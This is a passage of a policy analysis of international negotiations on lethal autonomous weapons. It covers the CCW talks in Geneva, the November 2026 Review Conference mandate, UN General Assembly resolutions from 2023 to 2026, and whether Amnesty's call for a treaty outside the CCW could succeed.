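The first cut hurts Amnesty most, because its case rests mainly on policing. But the CCW was never a promising forum for police rules. Its scope clause, which the parties amended in 2001, excludes riots and other disturbances that fall short of armed conflict. States could give a new protocol a wider scope, but only if nobody objected, and Russia had already resisted human rights language at the General Assembly. So Amnesty would have a reason to negotiate elsewhere even if the Geneva talks moved quickly. Coyle did not mention this reason in her 2021 statement, which was about the lack of progress.

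States also understood the agreed words differently. Türkiye could accept the report because it read the text as creating no new obligations. It put on record that "must" referred only to obligations each state already had, and that the references to human control did not require constant direct control. It added that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding instrument.

### The case for staying in Geneva

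At the preparatory meeting the following week, one delegation after another argued for keeping the issue within the CCW. India and Japan pointed out that the CCW includes the major military powers. South Korea said that those powers' involvement would keep the work practical and effective, and that writing rules in several forums could fragment the law.

Russia called the convention the best possible platform and said that discussing the matter elsewhere would be counterproductive. It also repeated its view that existing law was enough. A campaigner might think this confirms Coyle's point, since the state most opposed to a treaty prefers the one forum where it can veto one.

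That can't be the whole explanation, because South Africa, which wanted a treaty, also warned against moving the talks. It asked the Review Conference for a clear negotiating mandate and argued that only a forum including states with different security interests could produce real compromise. Austria, one of the governments that campaigners had looked to in 2021, also asked for negotiations on a CCW protocol and warned that another mandate only to discuss the issue would settle nothing. Panama went further and questioned whether the experts' group was worth keeping without a mandate to negotiate.

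Panama also suggested looking at Article 8 of the convention, under which a majority of the parties can call a conference on a new protocol. The 70 parties that supported negotiations would be enough to call one. But under the article, the conference is meant to agree on the protocol with the full participation of every state present, so opponents could probably still block it at the end.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

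Four days before the Seventh Review Conference opened on 16 November, Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) warned that a failure to act decisively would leave civilians "dangerously exposed". An Amnesty programme director told Common Dreams that autonomous weapons were "no longer a hypothetical future threat". The ICRC, supported by the UN Secretary-General and the Pope, wanted binding rules within a year.

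Drawing on reports by Politico and NPR, Stanciuc (2026) writes in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and blocked formal negotiations all week. Russia also kept out observers, including the European Union. The other delegations continued informally. The United States, which had set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October, proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Two EU diplomats said that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Türkiye and Israel also resisted binding rules.

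The European supporters of regulation had no common position. France proposed a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, while Germany backed an "international instrument" rather than a binding protocol. Halfway through the week, 98 states supported a legally binding instrument, as the Stop Killer Robots coalition announced in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The number made no formal difference because decisions required consensus. In the final hours, Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria softened their demands because, a Brazilian diplomat said, they were afraid of leaving with nothing.

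Negotiators announced a deal at 4:30 a.m. on Saturday 21 November. Over the next two years, states will "elaborate" an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons under international humanitarian law, and the experts will report back in 2028. The decision does not specify that the instrument must be legally binding. AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) quotes the conference's president, the Swiss diplomat Julien Thöni, as saying that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate".

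The verb in the Geneva mandate probably matters less than the missing adjective before "instrument". In 2019 the UN General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the result was a treaty. But that committee's mandate specified a convention, whereas the Geneva mandate specifies only an instrument.

Thöni presented the result as the start of work on an international agreement. He said the process should establish which weapons humanitarian law can forbid and which it can regulate. This goes beyond what the 2021 conference achieved and beyond the previous mandate, which allowed the experts to draft only elements of an instrument.

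Campaigners were much less pleased. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down" and said it set out no clear path to binding law. Coyle, now speaking for Human Rights Watch, told AFP that the outcome was "disappointing" and did not bring the urgent action needed for new rules, while the technology was "racing ahead". The ICRC (2026) regretted that states had not agreed on a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate" for a binding instrument.

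### Was Coyle right about the CCW?

She was right about the obstacle. Five years after her statement, Russia and the United States were still the most prominent opponents of a binding treaty, and they had more success cutting the text than the majority had strengthening it. The new mandate does not prevent them from doing the same in 2028. The Geneva talks now look more likely to produce a voluntary instrument than a treaty, and the instrument would probably apply only to armed conflict.

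Her judgement that the CCW could not make meaningful progress now seems too harsh. The experts' group has produced a description of autonomous weapons that both Russia and the United States accept. States negotiating elsewhere could use it, and those two governments would find it harder to dismiss a treaty over a definition they had agreed to. Even Human Rights Watch said in September that the group's text was a sufficient basis for negotiations and urged the parties to begin them within the CCW.

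Her alternative is harder to judge because states have not tried it. The 98 supporters want a binding instrument, but it is unclear how many would negotiate one without the major powers. South Africa has advised against doing so, and France and Germany have been willing to accept less than a treaty to keep everyone in the talks. Canada and Norway invited other governments to negotiate on mines and cluster munitions, and an external process on autonomous weapons would need a government prepared to do the same.

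## How has Amnesty responded to the General Assembly's resolutions, and could the Assembly deliver a treaty?

Amnesty responded to the General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons with a submission on policing, and it raised the issue again when the Assembly held consultations in New York in 2025. The Assembly could adopt a treaty by vote, as it did with the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013, so it would not need the consent of Russia or the United States. It has not yet opened negotiations on autonomous weapons, and there is no agreed treaty text to vote on.

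### What the Assembly can do

Each of the UN's 193 members has one vote in the General Assembly. A resolution there expresses the opinion of the states that vote for it but does not bind them, as the technology news site Computer Weekly explained in its coverage of these resolutions. Only the Security Council can pass binding resolutions. Under the UN Charter, an Assembly recommendation on peace and security needs two-thirds of the votes cast, not counting abstentions. Russia can block a decision in Geneva by itself, but in the Assembly it would need more than a third of the votes.

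The Assembly can also convene a conference to negotiate a treaty, decide whether the conference will work by consensus or by vote, and adopt the finished text. Voting would prevent a single state from blocking the treaty, but the treaty would bind only the states that join it.

### The resolutions of 2023 to 2026

Each draft goes to the First Committee, the Assembly's disarmament committee, and then to the full Assembly, known as the plenary. Every member can vote at both stages. The table gives votes for, votes against and abstentions.

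| Resolution | Main request | First Committee | Plenary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78/241 (2023) | A report by the Secretary-General on states' views | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 |
| 79/62 (2024) | Informal consultations in New York | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 |
| 80/57 (2025) | Completion of the Geneva experts' elements of an instrument | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 |

Austria put forward all three resolutions. The 2024 resolution did not open treaty negotiations because a few states, notably the United States, "vigorously opposed doing so", according to Human Rights Watch (2024). Stop Killer Robots also complains, in *The story so far*, that a small number of highly militarised states narrowed the text. None of these states had a veto, so Austria and its co-sponsors could probably have passed something stronger with fewer votes, but they presumably wanted a very large majority and were willing to accept a weaker text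 to get it. *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions* (Klare, 2024) reported that Alexander Kmentt, the Austrian diplomat who led much of the work on the resolution, regretted that it authorised only two days of talks and did not focus more on regulation.

In 2025 the sponsors asked for even less. Their resolution, the United Nations' *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), returns the matter to the CCW in Geneva and calls on its parties to finish their elements "with a view to future negotiations". It encourages "further exchanges" but does not schedule any. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) called it "extremely disappointing" that the resolution did not reflect the majority's wish to start negotiating.

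Despite this caution, the United States voted against the 2025 resolution, having supported the 2023 text. United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists Russia, Israel, Belarus, Burundi and North Korea as the other five states that voted against it in the plenary. China abstained, as it had in the two previous plenary votes. India had voted against in 2023 and abstained in 2024, but did neither in 2025.

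In autumn 2026, 163 states supported a further resolution in the First Committee, the Stop Killer Robots coalition announced in *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The comparable figure from a year earlier is the committee's 156 votes, not the plenary's 164. The committee recorded one more vote in favour in 2023 than in 2026, so support has been broad but has hardly grown. No negotiations had begun by late November, when Deen (2026) wrote in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* that states might still launch a treaty process outside the CCW.

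### Amnesty's submission

In resolution 78/241 the Assembly asked for views on the "humanitarian, legal, security, technological and ethical" problems of autonomous weapons, and it invited civil society to contribute. Human rights law is one of the legal perspectives on these weapons, so Amnesty International could write about the "intractable challenges" of law enforcement within the scope of that request, even though the Assembly did not ask about the police.

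The UN Secretary-General's report, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), summarises only governments' submissions in its main text and puts Amnesty's in an annex. Several governments shared Amnesty's doubt that autonomous weapons could comply with human rights law. They may not have taken this point from Amnesty, because they were preparing their own submissions during the same months. The report mentions police use in only one sentence, in a paragraph otherwise about terrorists and criminals acquiring the weapons.

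The Secretary-General, António Guterres, came closer to Amnesty's position in his conclusions, where he called the autonomous targeting of humans "a moral line that must not be crossed". But he asked for a narrower treaty than that suggests, one that would prohibit systems that function without human control and "cannot be used in compliance with international humanitarian law", and regulate the others. Such a ban might not cover a drone that fired tear gas at a peacetime demonstration.

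According to Human Rights Watch, a review by the Stop Killer Robots coalition's research project found that 47 of the 58 submissions from states supported some form of prohibition or regulation. That figure includes governments that wanted to keep the subject in Geneva, so it is a poor guide to how many would negotiate in New York.

### The consultations of May 2025

Officials from 96 countries attended the Assembly's consultations in New York on 12 and 13 May 2025. Human Rights Watch (2025) reported that at least two dozen of those countries had not joined the CCW. They can observe the Geneva talks but cannot take part in decisions, whereas they have an equal vote in the Assembly.

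Amnesty's policing argument received more attention here than in the main text of the Secretary-General's report. On the first day Nicole van Rooijen, the executive director of Stop Killer Robots, summarised the annex for the delegates in a speech, *Summary of ANNEX II of the UN SG’s report* (Van Rooijen, 2025). She credited Amnesty with the point that a ban on systems that target people would effectively keep autonomous weapons out of policing. She did not single out any other campaign group's submission by name. Amnesty also had a speaker on the panel at a side event where Human Rights Watch and Harvard's clinic presented *A Hazard to Human Rights*.

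Three days before the meeting, Amnesty's American section had published an appeal, *This is Real Life, Not Science Fiction* (Sabeh, 2025). Sabeh urged all states to call for human rights standards and to consider uses outside armed conflict, especially law enforcement. She hoped the discussions could produce a draft text as a foundation for treaty negotiations. She argued for haste because limits that respect human rights would be politically, if not practically, impossible once such weapons had spread and people saw them as normal.

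States did part of what she asked. Algeria, El Salvador and Ireland raised the right to life, and delegates discussed policing as well as war. But they did not produce a draft, and the Assembly had never asked for one. The mandate for the consultations was to "further the international community's understanding" of the issues. That December the Assembly noted the consultations "with appreciation" and did not order any more.

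None of these documents quotes Coyle on the resolutions. Sabeh wrote the American appeal, and Mary Wareham was Human Rights Watch's spokesperson on the 2023 and 2024 resolutions. Coyle called for an "external process" in December 2021, before the Assembly had passed any resolution on the subject.

### The 2026 deadline

Guterres first called in July 2023 for states to conclude a binding treaty by 2026. He repeated the call that October with Mirjana Spoljaric, the ICRC's president, then in his 2024 report and at the New York consultations. The Assembly never gave the deadline much attention. In resolution 80/57 it noted his calls to "commence negotiations" but left out the year.

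By August 2026 there was no realistic chance of meeting Guterres's deadline. That month the UN and the Red Cross issued another joint appeal, warning that "the risks have intensified", according to the International Center for Transitional Justice's news item *UN and Red Cross Step Up Call for International Rules* (2026). In November, Deen reported, Guterres asked the CCW's Review Conference only to move towards negotiating a binding instrument. Governments alone can decide to negotiate, and the year is ending without a treaty or formal negotiations on one. Guterres's term as Secretary-General ends on 31 December.

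### The Arms Trade Treaty as a precedent

Coyle had seen the Assembly bypass a veto while campaigning for the Arms Trade Treaty, which began much as the present resolutions did. In December 2006 the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views on a possible treaty. Experts and a working group then discussed it, and in 2009 the Assembly decided to hold a negotiating conference. The conference would make decisions by consensus, which the United States had made a condition of its support.

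Negotiators failed to finish the treaty in July 2012, when the United States and others asked for more time. The consensus rule allowed the large arms exporters to shape the text, but it also allowed Iran, North Korea and Syria to block it at a second conference, which ended on 28 March 2013. Supporters then took the treaty to the Assembly, where the three governments could not stop the rest from adopting it on 2 April, by 154 votes to 3 with 23 abstentions. The United States voted in favour, while Russia, China and India abstained.

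Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons can't yet repeat this because they have no agreed text, whereas in March 2013 states had a complete treaty that nearly all of them accepted. The text that the Geneva experts adopted in September 2026 was only a first step towards talks, AFP reported. Argentina told the Secretary-General that it and 12 other states had proposed a draft CCW protocol in 2022 and revised it in 2023, according to the United Nations report. But the CCW's parties have never agreed to negotiate on that draft or any other.

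The opponents are also much stronger this time. Iran, North Korea and Syria were isolated in 2013, whereas the opponents of a binding treaty on autonomous weapons include Russia and the United States. In 2006 the United States cast the only vote against starting work on an arms trade treaty, but by 2009 it supported negotiations. On autonomous weapons it has moved the other way, supporting the 2023 resolution and then voting against the 2025 one. Both changes came after a new president took office, so the present position may not last.

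Another, less important difference is that the Assembly set up the arms trade conference itself, while the CCW is a separate treaty with its own parties. But in 1996 the Assembly adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty after India had blocked it in the Conference on Disarmament, another Geneva body that works by consensus. The Assembly could also adopt a text from the CCW's experts, as a standalone treaty rather than a CCW protocol. The test ban has still not entered into force, because 44 named states must ratify it first and some have refused. The Arms Trade Treaty needed only 50 ratifications, from any states, and took effect in December 2014.

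The earliest obvious opportunity would come in 2028, when the Geneva experts are due to report on their new mandate. If they had a strong text and only a few governments were blocking it, supporters could take it to the General Assembly. But opponents can also use the consensus rule to weaken the text before then. Russia and the United States have already used it to remove provisions that Amnesty wants, and the Assembly would gain little by adopting what was left.

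### The case against moving to New York

In 2024, several governments had already warned the Secretary-General against parallel talks. They argued that two groups of negotiators might settle on different definitions, and that small foreign ministries would have to send people to both. Other governments thought that wider discussions could help if they supported the Geneva experts. Klare quotes Kmentt as taking a similar view. Kmentt wanted the Geneva talks to become treaty negotiations, and the Assembly to generate momentum for regulation.

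The objection that the Assembly would duplicate work in Geneva has been weak so far, because the Assembly has held only two days of informal talks. The objection would be stronger if the Assembly opened full negotiations before 2028, but it still would not apply to policing, which the Geneva text leaves out. The Assembly can deal with human rights and security together, and in resolution 80/57 it affirmed that human rights law applies to autonomous weapons. However, all three resolutions have "lethal" in their titles, and the 2025 one places the work within the purposes of the CCW, so the Assembly has not made much use of its wider scope.

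The states that build these weapons could attend an Assembly conference, but they could also stay away or refuse to join the treaty. That happened with the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which states negotiated in 2017 after a majority vote in the Assembly. It had 74 parties by October 2025, according to the United Nations, and none of them has nuclear weapons. The Arms Trade Treaty has done somewhat better. China joined in 2020, but Russia never signed, and the United States signed without ratifying.

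Supporters might well have the votes to open negotiations. In May 2025 Human Rights Watch counted more than 120 countries in favour of negotiating a treaty. If 120 voted for a conference, opponents would need more than 60 votes to deny it a two-thirds majority. Only six states voted against the 2025 resolution, but it left the work in Geneva, and some states that voted for it might reject a conference in New York. Even Austria still wanted to negotiate within the CCW in September 2026.
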